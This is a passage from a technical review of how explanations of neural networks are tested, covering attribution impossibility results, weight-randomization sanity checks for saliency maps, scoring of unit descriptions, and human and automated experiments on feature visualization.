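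The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and must decide which of two behaviors the model has within some distance of x. Let p₀ be the user's lowest probability of a correct answer across all models with the first behavior, and p₁ the lowest across all models with the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin already reaches this limit, since ½ + ½ = 1. The theorem requires that some of the baseline lie outside that neighborhood of x and that the class of possible models include functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

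Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can also mislead outside worst cases like p₀ and p₁, which training might never produce. For a family of simple polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they checked whether the attributions predicted the effect of moving one feature by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment.

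The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. The theorem cannot fully explain the image results, because it does not cover the plain gradient. The tabular results are more informative, because each image test concerned a single pixel, and few people who look at a heat map want to know about one pixel.

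The theorem does not apply in some cases. For a linear model, all the tested methods recover the model's behavior exactly. The plain gradient is reliable for a small enough change, though how small depends on the model. An auditor can also query the network directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the auditor wants to know whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 ever moves the output by 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives a detection probability of 1 − 0.6ⁿ after n random queries, or 92 percent after five, with no false alarms. For ten features at once, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

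The theorem does not make a complete attribution false. Scores of 3 and 3 for the product are a correct division of 6 under stated rules. They just do not answer what happens when x₁ goes from 2 to 2.1, and a user with that question should ask it of the network. (Similar impossibility theorems exist for feature visualization.)

### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that some heat maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no network. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the network recognized the bird by its shape, even if the attribution method has only traced the edges in the photograph.

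Their first check compares an attribution method's heat map for a trained network with its map for the same network after randomization. In the cascading version, they replaced the weights with random values layer by layer, working down from the top layer, nearest the output, until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In a second version, they randomized each layer separately and kept the learned weights in all the others. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

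The four measures of similarity do not all detect the same changes. Two use the Spearman correlation to compare how two maps rank the pixels, one with the signs of the scores and one without. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and the last measure correlates histograms of the directions in which brightness changes in each map.

Maps from the plain gradient changed substantially when the weights changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their effect on the class score. Maps from guided backpropagation did not change at any stage on any of the networks, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by guided backpropagation's. Adebayo and colleagues cite a possible explanation from earlier theoretical work, which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs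 the input.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. The bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and the maps also resembled the originals by SSIM, the histogram measure and the rank correlation without signs. But the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Both methods multiply something like a gradient by the input. On a handwritten digit with a black background of zeros, every background pixel gets a score of zero whatever the network has learned, so the digit's shape is visible even when the gradients are random. Sundararajan and Taly replied to an earlier version of the study in *A Note about* (2018). Integrated Gradients passes the cascading check when the test uses signed scores, so the original failure came partly from discarding the signs.

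In the second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed. The guided backpropagation map also changed visibly, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit in the image. Someone who saw only the map from the network with shuffled labels could easily have taken it for a reasonable explanation.

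A network can produce an edge-like gradient map before any training. One example is a small network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter at every position of a grayscale image, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby results were positive. In a uniform region, the pattern of positive results is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the gradient changes too.

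An attribution method can pass a sanity check and still be wrong. Sarpong and Commey call the two tests necessary but not sufficient. Suppose f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a method gives w₂ to x₁ and w₁ to x₂. Its scores change whenever the weights change, so it passes the weight check even though it assigns the scores to the wrong features.

A failed randomization check can be ambiguous too. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some methods seem to fail because of the task, not because they ignore the weights. For example, if handwritten digits always appear on a black background, a network trained on true labels and one trained on shuffled labels may both have to rely on the pen strokes, and then two correct heat maps would look alike. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text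 classification* (2021) that every method that leaves gradients unmodified responds to random weights, but they warned that this behavior depends on how one draws the random values.

### Noise passes, and some similarity is correct

Ranking methods higher the more their maps change in the randomization check can contradict the results of a removal test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. For the removal test, they took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers, replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph one by one with blurred copies, and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test, but did worse than these gradient-based methods on the randomization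 check.

Part of the discrepancy comes from the way SSIM measures similarity. For two patches A and B, one factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01. Identical patches have a covariance of 1, so the factor is 1. Unrelated patches have a covariance of 0, so the factor is about 0.005. A method that ignored the network and produced new random noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score on this check, which rewards explanations that change when the weights do. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise to some extent, which gives the plain gradient an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

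Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should often partly survive randomization of the top layers. The lower layers are unchanged, and if they do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the lake should get a low score both before and after randomization. In a VGG-16 classifier with random weights above layer 12, LRP still gave the lake and the grass low scores.

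Strong activations tend to matter even after a network's weights are randomized. A neuron might receive two groups of activations, equal in number, with every activation in the first at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the weights are random with an average of zero, then by Binder and colleagues' theorem, the chance that the second group contributes more to a positive total is at most about 3 percent. The bound rises to 25 percent if there are a hundred small activations for each large one. A photograph's salient regions can therefore stay salient when the weights are random.

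Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged in many modern networks, provide a stronger example. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, because much of the signal had bypassed that layer. LRP's map hardly changed, which was correct. Implementation invariance leads to the same conclusion, since under that axiom new weights justify a new map only if they change the function.

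The removal test in this comparison may favor smooth heat maps over noisy ones, because Binder and colleagues ranked patches by their average score. Song and colleagues had already raised scores on two other removal tests simply by blurring the heat maps. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a removal test is imperfect and that its results depend on the kind of damage. Their comparison shows that the two tests disagree, but it does not show that guided backpropagation is faithful.

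Binder and colleagues' arguments don't fully justify a map that never changes. The argument about intact lower layers applies only while those layers are intact, and Adebayo and colleagues eventually randomized every layer. Guided backpropagation's maps were the same even then, although the network's predictions no longer reflected its training. Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the check, but they recommend using it only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

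### Repaired tests and their use since 2024

Binder and colleagues suggested repairing the check by comparing scores only for the parts of the input to which the network responds, or by leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. Both repairs require knowledge of the particular network, but part of the original check's appeal was that it applied to any network.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two more general versions of the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). *Smooth MPRT* averages the results over several noisy copies of each input to reduce the influence of noise in the heat maps. *Efficient MPRT*, which first appeared in the 2023 workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited*, randomizes all the weights at once and measures how much more complex (roughly, more disordered) the map becomes, instead of comparing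 the two maps pixel by pixel. Pure noise should no longer score well, because it is as disordered before randomization as after. Hedström and colleagues report that both versions made the test more reliable.

Efficient MPRT removes one way for a method to pass without merit, but it assumes that a random network should have a messier heat map than a trained one. That seems plausible for a deep classifier, but the 3 × 3 filter shows that an untrained network can produce tidy outlines. A faithful method could then get a poor score for showing them.

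The original check remains in common use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, describes versions that randomize the whole network, one layer, or successive layers from either end. The choice has consequences, because randomizing from the bottom destroys the lower-layer features that keep maps similar in Binder and colleagues' analysis. (Researchers use randomized networks as a control for descriptions of units, too.)

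A new attribution method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) produces maps that can look like the output of an edge detector, a resemblance that had worried Adebayo and colleagues. The paper therefore reports a check on 100 ImageNet photographs with all weights randomized. The maps for the trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.278. When both were thresholded at 0.5, they shared only 4.2 percent of the area that either covered. This is decent evidence that the maps depend on training, but the check can establish little more than that. The correlation may not be a defect, because both networks had the same architecture and received the same photographs.

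*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers and defines the change in a map as one minus the absolute value of the correlation. Taking the absolute value brings back the problem with signs. If randomization flipped the sign of every score, the correlation would be −1 and the measured change would be zero, even though each pixel's score would now mean the opposite.

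*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the known shortcomings of the randomization check and uses it only as a complementary diagnostic. When the last three layers of a VGG16 classifier were randomized, the maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Binder and colleagues' analysis would predict some similarity because the convolutional layers were intact, but it does not require a nearly identical ranking. Randomizing every layer would be more informative, because intact lower layers could no longer explain a match.

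## Why do these tests not carry over to explanations of units?

The tests so far all start from a list of scores, one for each pixel or word of a single input. An explanation of a hidden unit, such as the label "dog" or a feature visualization, does not contain such a list.

Researchers can make a heat map for a unit's activation and run the deletion test on it, but this tests only the heat map, so testing the unit's label requires a different procedure.

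### A description has no ranking of parts to remove

To run a deletion test on the label "dog", a person or an object detector would first have to find the dog in each photograph. The test could then black out the dogs and record how far the activation falls. Apart from the usual problems with black fill, this would check only whether the unit responds to dogs, and not whether it also responds to other things. The earlier unit takes the larger of a dog score and a car score, so blacking out the dog should remove nearly all the activation on an ordinary dog photograph. The label would pass on all 500 dog photographs, even though it misses the 500 cars.

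Without a ranking, researchers cannot use removal tests, so they usually test explanations of units by comparing activations across inputs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored hidden units using images in which people had labeled objects, parts, textures and other visual concepts. Their score, intersection over union (IoU), is the area where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of these holds. Kopf and colleagues generate pictures from a unit's description and check whether these pictures activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do.

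### The choice of dataset is part of the claim

A deletion score is usually an average over many photographs, but each heat map is right or wrong about its own photograph. A description of a unit is not about any one photograph, so its score depends on which inputs are used to test it. Oikarinen and colleagues write that score as a function of the network, the description and these inputs, the *probing dataset*.

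The dog-or-car unit shows how much IoU depends on the dataset. Suppose the unit counts as active when its activation is at least 5, and IoU is computed by counting whole photographs instead of areas. In the original 10,000 photographs, the unit is active on 1,000 and the label "dog" fits 500 of those, so the IoU is 0.5. In a collection with dogs and other pets but no cars, the IoU is 1. In a collection with 500 dogs and 4,500 cars, it is 0.1. The unit and the label are the same each time, and each score is correct for its dataset. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it came from.

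Oikarinen and colleagues think the choice of dataset only partly explains the shifting meanings that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for BERT's neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the sentences with the highest activations, and Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this is an unreliable way to judge a description on any dataset. They also recommend scoring a description on inputs that were not used to write it, because a description that only fits the quirks of a few examples can otherwise look accurate.

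### Hidden units have no labels

Some tests use only the last layer because each output unit has a known class name, such as "feather", while hidden units have no such labels. Kopf and colleagues point out that descriptions from INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, two methods for describing neurons, had been compared with known answers only for output neurons. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) used the last layer of Inception-V1 to check feature visualization because they consider the selectivity of its units "perfectly well-known". That seems too strong, since the network's top guess is wrong on about 31 percent of ImageNet's validation images. The class name describes what the unit was trained to detect, which can differ from what it actually responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones, so a test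 that works on output neurons may not work on hidden ones.

The lack of labels is a weak argument that hidden units cannot be tested, though. Nobody knows the correct heat map for a photograph either, and researchers built removal tests anyway. Testing a description of a hidden unit means comparing the unit's activations with a record of which inputs fit the description. The activations are fully available, because anyone can run an input through the network and read them off. Labeled datasets provide the record for a fixed list of concepts, which is how Bau and colleagues could score hidden units. A free-form description usually has no such record, so someone has to judge the inputs or generate new ones.

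Another approach is to ask people for the correct description and measure how closely a method's wording matches it. MILAN, a method that writes free-form descriptions, was evaluated this way. Oikarinen and colleagues object that many units have no single correct description, because they respond to several unrelated things or to a graphical pattern that has no name. Kopf and colleagues add that the people in such studies typically see only the images that activate the unit most, which is how the dog-or-car unit got its wrong label.

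### Someone has to read the explanation

A computer can sort the scores in a heat map and black out pixels without interpreting anything, but when the explanation is a sentence or a picture, a person or a model must first use it to make a prediction. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly activate a channel and asked which of two new photographs would also do so. In the method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, a language model uses a description to predict the activation on each word or word fragment of a text. Kopf and colleagues use a text-to-image model for this step.

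The resulting score depends on both the explanation and the reader. A good explanation can score poorly because the reader is weak. MILAN did badly on Kopf and colleagues' test, and they suspect this was partly because image generators struggle with abstract descriptions such as "white areas". A reader can also do well without using the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a fixed guess about where activity occurs beat GPT-4's predictions on OpenAI's benchmark. More generally, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automatic scores to choices about how to run the pipeline.

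A control helps with the second problem. Borowski and colleagues included trials without any explanatory images, and Chen compared the real explanations with shuffled ones. If removing or shuffling the explanations barely lowers the score, they contributed little. But these controls cannot show whether a low score comes from a false explanation or from a reader who misunderstood a true one. Testing with different readers partly addresses this, because a description that fails with several of them is probably bad.

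*Network Dissection* scores units by a simple overlap of areas, but this score still depends on how people interpreted each concept when they labeled the images. They had to decide, for example, whether a wolf or a toy dog counts as a dog. Their interpretation is at least the same for every unit in the test.

### A unit has causes and effects

Oikarinen and colleagues divide the network at the unit, which in simplified notation gives

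f(x) = g(u(x), r(x))

Here r(x) is the list of activations of the other units in the same layer, and g is the rest of the network. An *input-based* explanation approximates u(x), the unit's activation. An *output-based* explanation approximates the effect on g of setting that activation to a chosen value z while leaving r(x) unchanged.

A unit in a language model might be active on the word "New" and make "York" more likely as the next word. The explanations "responds to the word New" and "promotes the word York" would both be correct, and neither follows from the other. A heat map for the network's output does not have this ambiguity, because it covers the whole path from input to output.

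Oikarinen and colleagues evaluate only input-based explanations, which are more common and also apply to directions in activation space that have no direct effect on the output. But they consider output-based explanations equally important, and suggest that leaving them out may be the most significant limitation of their framework. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises the related objection that *Network Dissection* does not show whether removing a unit would change how the network handles the concept.

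The complaint matters if someone uses the label "dog" to explain why the network predicted a dog, but not if the label is only meant to describe u(x). A unit can be active on exactly the dogs even if the later layers don't use it and switching it off changes nothing. One solution is to report two scores for the same description, as *SAEExplainer* (2026) does for sparse autoencoder features. Its input score checks whether texts written to match the description activate the feature. For the output score, the network writes some texts with the feature amplified and others with random other features amplified, and a language model has to use the description to pick out the first group.

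### The nearest counterparts

Each family of local tests has a rough equivalent for units, but the equivalent answers a somewhat different question.

| Test of local attributions | Nearest test for units | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Removing highlighted pixels or words | Ablation: setting the unit's activation to zero or an average value | Ablation measures the unit's effects, not what activates it |
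| Axioms | Tampering with the concept labels | Tampering checks the scoring formula, not an explanation |
| Randomizing the network's weights | Describing units in a randomized network | A random unit can have a correct description |
| Planting a relevant feature in the input | Building a synthetic unit with a known rule | A built unit may be simpler than a trained one |

Oikarinen and colleagues' label-tampering tests start with a concept that correctly describes a unit and a list of the inputs that contain that concept. One test deletes about half of the labels at random, and the other adds about as many false labels as there were true ones. A sound scoring formula should give a lower score in both cases. As with axioms, failing either test shows that the formula has a defect whatever explanation it is scoring, but a formula that passes both may still be poor.

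The idea for label tampering came from Adebayo and colleagues' randomization checks, but those checks tested methods for making heat maps, whereas label tampering tests a way of grading explanations. Researchers have also tested ways of grading local attributions. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that the attribution method ranked highest by one faithfulness score was often ranked lowest by another. Because label tampering also tests a way of grading, it is closer to Tomsett and colleagues' work than to the axioms in the table.

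Weight randomization changes meaning the most when applied to explanations of units, because a randomized network has units with their own behavior, which a description can capture accurately. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with random weights may respond mainly to edges, so the description "edges" would deserve a high score. Comparing the trained and randomized networks can show whether training makes units easier to describe, but a high score on the randomized network does not by itself mean the test is broken. Bau and colleagues used a different control, in which they replaced the units of a trained network with random linear combinations of them. This keeps the trained layer but mixes its individual units, so it tests whether the match with human concepts is specific to those units.

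To plant features, Poerner and colleagues joined sentences from documents on different topics. When a network assigns the combined text to one topic, the most relevant word should usually come from a document on that topic. But to test explanations of units, researchers have to plant the answer inside the network. Geirhos and colleagues did so with a small circuit whose final unit responds to one thing in natural photographs and to another during feature visualization.

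### How long the gap lasted

Researchers have for years described tests of global explanations as missing or neglected, but they don't all make the same claim. In 2018, Poerner and colleagues set global methods aside because these "represent average behavior" and have limited value for explaining a specific prediction. They were choosing what to study, which is poor evidence that nobody was testing global methods.

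In 2020, Borowski and colleagues wrote that researchers had evaluated only "decision-level" explanation methods quantitatively. Taken literally, this was wrong, because Bau and colleagues had scored hidden units in *Network Dissection* three years earlier. The error is understandable, because Bau and colleagues presented the score more as a measure of how interpretable a network's units are than as a test of whether an explanation is true, although it can serve as both. Borowski and colleagues also claimed, more narrowly, that theirs was the first study of how well people can predict intermediate activations, and *Network Dissection* does not contradict that.

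Most work on evaluating explanations of units appears to be recent. Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) bring 19 evaluation studies under one framework, and only four of the studies in their table appeared before 2023. In the earliest, from 2015, people judged whether a unit's top-activating images fit a label. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out Borowski and colleagues' experiment. The studies typically used only one or two scoring formulas each and rarely justified the choice.

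This explains how Kopf and colleagues could still call the evaluation of non-local explanations "a largely neglected research area" in 2024. Tests existed by then, but inventors of description methods mostly evaluated their own work by their own criteria, and the results were hard to compare. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names two systems that dominate the scoring of text descriptions for sparse autoencoder features. One is OpenAI's from 2023, and the other is Delphi, which the research group EleutherAI introduced in 2024 and which costs roughly 150 times less to run. Tests for text descriptions of what activates a unit are no longer scarce, and the dispute is now about which of them to trust.

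The old claim still fits some other kinds of global explanation. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that feature visualization lacked good sanity checks. They supplied one, but quantitative tests of optimized images still seem rare. Descriptions of a unit's effects have been tested much less than descriptions of its causes. TCAV is a popular method that finds a direction in activation space for a concept chosen by a person. Oikarinen and colleagues single it out as completely lacking an evaluation of whether the directions it finds are good. Even for text descriptions, they knew of no study with human raters that used a scoring formula that passes both label-tampering tests.

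## Can people predict a unit's response from images that excite it?

Researchers can test how well an optimized image, or a set of top-activating photographs, explains a unit by asking people to use it to predict the unit's activation on new images. A research group in Tübingen, Germany, has run several such experiments since 2020, and optimized images did worse than many researchers had expected.

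### Making an optimized image

Researchers call the step-by-step optimization behind a feature visualization gradient ascent, and the constraints that keep it away from noise regularization. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the goal as a formula, which in simplified notation is

x* = arg max [u(x) − λR(x)]

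Here u(x) is the activation, R(x) is a regularization penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose one candidate image is noise with an activation of 20 and a penalty of 15, and another shows fur with an activation of 12 and a penalty of 2. The noise scores higher when λ is 0, by 20 to 12, but the fur scores higher when λ is 1, by 10 to 5. The higher-scoring image changes when λ passes about 0.62. Nothing in the network determines λ, so whoever chooses it has some control over what the picture shows, which is why regularization raises a question of faithfulness.

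Other forms of regularization have the same problem. Blurring the image at every step removes noise, but it also removes sharp edges that the unit may respond to. Some methods restrict the search to images from a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. The results look convincing, but Fel and colleagues point out that nobody can tell how much comes from the network under study and how much from the generator. They call the methods without a generator faithful because those methods depend only on the network under study. That seems too generous, since they also say that blurring suppresses genuine features.

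### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested channels of Inception V1. In the standard trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. Between the groups were two new photographs from ImageNet, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant chose the photograph they thought activated the channel more, with a 50 percent chance of being right by guessing. They then rated their confidence and learned the right answer.

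In the first experiment, 10 participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time when the reference images were feature visualizations. With natural photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, participants were right 92 percent of the time, answered about 3.7 seconds faster, and felt more confident. Without reference images, they did little better than chance.

In a second experiment, 23 participants were 72 percent accurate with feature visualizations and 91 percent with photographs presented the same way. The advantage of photographs is therefore fairly well supported, but accuracy with feature visualizations was ten points lower than in the first experiment, which used the same task, so neither figure is precise. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73 percent with a photograph and about 65 percent with a feature visualization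 (65 in the paper's abstract, 64 in its main text).

Experts on image networks did no better than lay participants. Participants did slightly better on channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. This is weak evidence that hand-picking makes no difference, because an experiment with ten participants could easily miss a modest effect. Participants also disagreed widely about how intuitive the visualizations were, and Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when someone identified the correct photograph.

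Natural reference images might have an unfair advantage in this task because the photographs to be judged are also natural images that produce extreme responses. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how units behave on natural inputs. They add that supporters of feature visualization see its independence from natural images as a strength, since an optimized image should show more precisely what the unit responds to. These are good reasons for the comparison, but they don't explain how participants reached the right answer. If a unit responds to dogs and most of the dogs stand on grass, a participant could choose correctly by matching the grass, without realizing that the unit responds to dogs.

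### Less extreme photographs

Borowski and colleagues took the test photographs from opposite extremes of activation, where pairs are easiest to tell apart, because they wanted to find the best performance people could reach. They warned that this performance might not hold for photographs with less extreme activations.

Testing only the extremes leaves most of a unit's range untested. The dog-or-car unit's nine top photographs all show dogs, and so do the next few, from which the strongly activating test photograph would come. Someone who concludes that the unit detects dogs gets every trial right without learning that 500 photographs of cars also activate it. If the stronger photograph instead came at random from all 1,000 that activate the unit, and the weaker one from the other 9,000, the same person would be right whenever the stronger photograph showed a dog but would have to guess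 when it showed a car. Expected accuracy would fall to 75 percent. A later proof shows that, in general, the extremes do not determine the rest of the function.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tried less extreme photographs as part of a much larger experiment. They first repeated the easy task with more than 1,900 crowd workers on 767 units from nine image networks. With natural photographs as references, accuracy was about 80 percent for every network, and higher than with feature visualizations. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and two had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Neither size nor extra data made units easier to predict, and units in the newest designs were harder to predict than those in GoogLeNet,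 which was almost a decade old.

For two of the networks, they then kept the reference images the same but took the test photographs from less extreme points in the activation range. In the mildest version, the stronger photograph came from the 99th percentile, so in a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 would activate the unit more. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell almost to chance with feature visualizations. With natural references, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. They did not test feature visualizations at those percentiles because accuracy with them was already so low. Units that people found easy with the most extreme photographs were not always easy with less extreme ones.

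The harder task would be unfair to participants if the less extreme photographs activated the unit for a different reason than the reference images did. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the units' activations formed one peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, and concluded that the photographs probably activated the units for the same reason. But a single peak can include activations with different causes. In the dog-or-car unit, activations for dogs and cars overlap between 6 and 8, so a graph of all its activations might not show separate peaks.

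Whether the task was unfair to the participants hardly matters for judging the explanation, though. If a unit also responds to a second feature that the reference images leave out, and participants therefore fail to predict its response to photographs with that feature, the explanation is incomplete.

### Hiding part of a photograph

If feature visualization separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause, people who have studied the images should be able to predict how the response changes when part of a photograph is removed. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tests this.

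The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in Inception V1 and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square with the average color of the pixels beneath it. They tried every position for the square and kept the two versions with the highest and lowest activation. Participants saw both and had to pick the one with the higher activation. They could no longer answer by matching the general scene, because both versions showed the same one.

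The study recruited 323 crowd workers. Each saw only one of five kinds of reference images, and the analysis used 50 people for each kind:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

The abstract gives 68 percent for feature visualizations. Participants did significantly better with any kind of reference image than with none, but feature visualizations had no significant advantage over the other kinds. Two of the researchers did the whole task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

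People do better than chance without reference images because photographs are predictable. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible is correct 63 percent of the time, as is always choosing the version whose square covers the less varied patch. Reference images raised people's accuracy by about 7 points, to only about 4 points above either rule.

The ten-point advantage of natural photographs in the first task disappeared here. Part of that advantage may have come from matching backgrounds, as with the dogs on grass. The change of participants is probably not the explanation, because crowd workers also showed the advantage when they did the first task. But the two tasks differ in other ways too, and neither experiment isolated the effect of backgrounds.

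The fill color is a problem, as it was for deletion tests. A flat square can raise or lower an activation by adding edges to the photograph, and a person with a correct idea of what the unit detects could not predict this. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size is also a limitation, because a large square may cover both the important feature and its surroundings. People did better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, so some of the errors come from pairs with nearly equal effects. Accuracy also varied a lot between units, and was close to chance for most of them and clearly below chance for one.

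### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

By the 2023 study's estimate, testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet with people would require more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore automated the easy task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and was tuned to match people's ratings.

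Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the sets of strongly and weakly activating reference images, and let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two test photographs. The average similarity between a photograph q and a set E is s(q, E). The method compares how much more each photograph resembles the strongly activating set than the weakly activating one:

Δ = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

A positive Δ means that the method picks the right photograph. A standard S-shaped function, σ, turns Δ into a probability, p = σ(αΔ), where the constant α sets how steeply p rises with Δ. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

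For example, if q⁺ has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30 to the two sets and q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.40, then Δ = 0.30 − (−0.05) = 0.35. Zimmermann and colleagues give α as 0.16, but they apparently divide by it rather than multiply, which gives a probability of 0.90 in this example. The paper reports scores of 0.99, but multiplying could not produce a score above about 0.66, because DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1.

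The score agrees well with human accuracy. With DreamSim, the correlation between the two was 0.80 for individual units, and even a perfect method would have reached only about 0.82 because of random variation in the human answers. The correlation between network averages was 0.98 across the networks from the 2023 study. This is weaker evidence, because an older similarity measure did equally well on network averages but reached only about 0.5 for individual units.

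Zimmermann and colleagues also made predictions in advance. They picked the highest- and lowest-scoring untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then recruited 236 new participants. The participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, and the correlation for these new units was 0.85.

Automated scoring covered more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. As one ResNet-50 trained, its average jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined while its accuracy kept improving. The researchers suspect that networks first learn simple detectors for colors and basic shapes, and later replace them with complex ones that are harder to recognize. Even before training, the score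 was above chance, and many units seemed to respond to color.

In a first comparison, sparse autoencoder features from one GoogLeNet layer scored about the same as the original units, which already averaged 0.91. In a ResNet-50 layer where the units averaged 0.854, features scored up to 0.922.

A high score is harder to interpret. DreamSim measures how similar pictures are, without any hypothesis about what the unit detects, yet it predicts people's success almost as well as the noise in their answers allows. This suggests that people may also solve the easy task largely by matching pictures, without working out a rule. The dog-or-car unit would probably score very well, since every strongly activating photograph in the test is another dog. A high score shows that a unit's top photographs resemble each other and differ from its bottom ones, but it doesn't show that "dog" is an adequate description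 of the unit.

The main results again use the most extreme photographs, but the method also works with less extreme ones, and the paper includes a version that uses the 98th percentile. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that training networks to raise the score could produce networks that score well but remain hard for people to understand.

### Scores that reward realistic images

Fel and colleagues wanted to compare methods of making feature visualizations. Their own method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It fixes the strength of each wave at the average for natural photographs and optimizes only the positions of the waves' light and dark bands. This keeps the image from filling with the fine noise that had ruined visualizations of newer networks.

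They proposed three scores for visualizations of output units, whose class names are known. The numbers here are for FlexiViT, an image network, and the older method is from *Feature Visualization*.

| Score | What it measures | MACO | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | Distance from the image to photographs of the same class, inside the network | 1473 | 1815 |
| FID (lower is better) | Difference between the visualizations as a group and photographs of the same class | 231 | 250 |
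| Transferability (higher is better) | Accuracy of six other classifiers on the visualizations | 64–96% | 25–61% |

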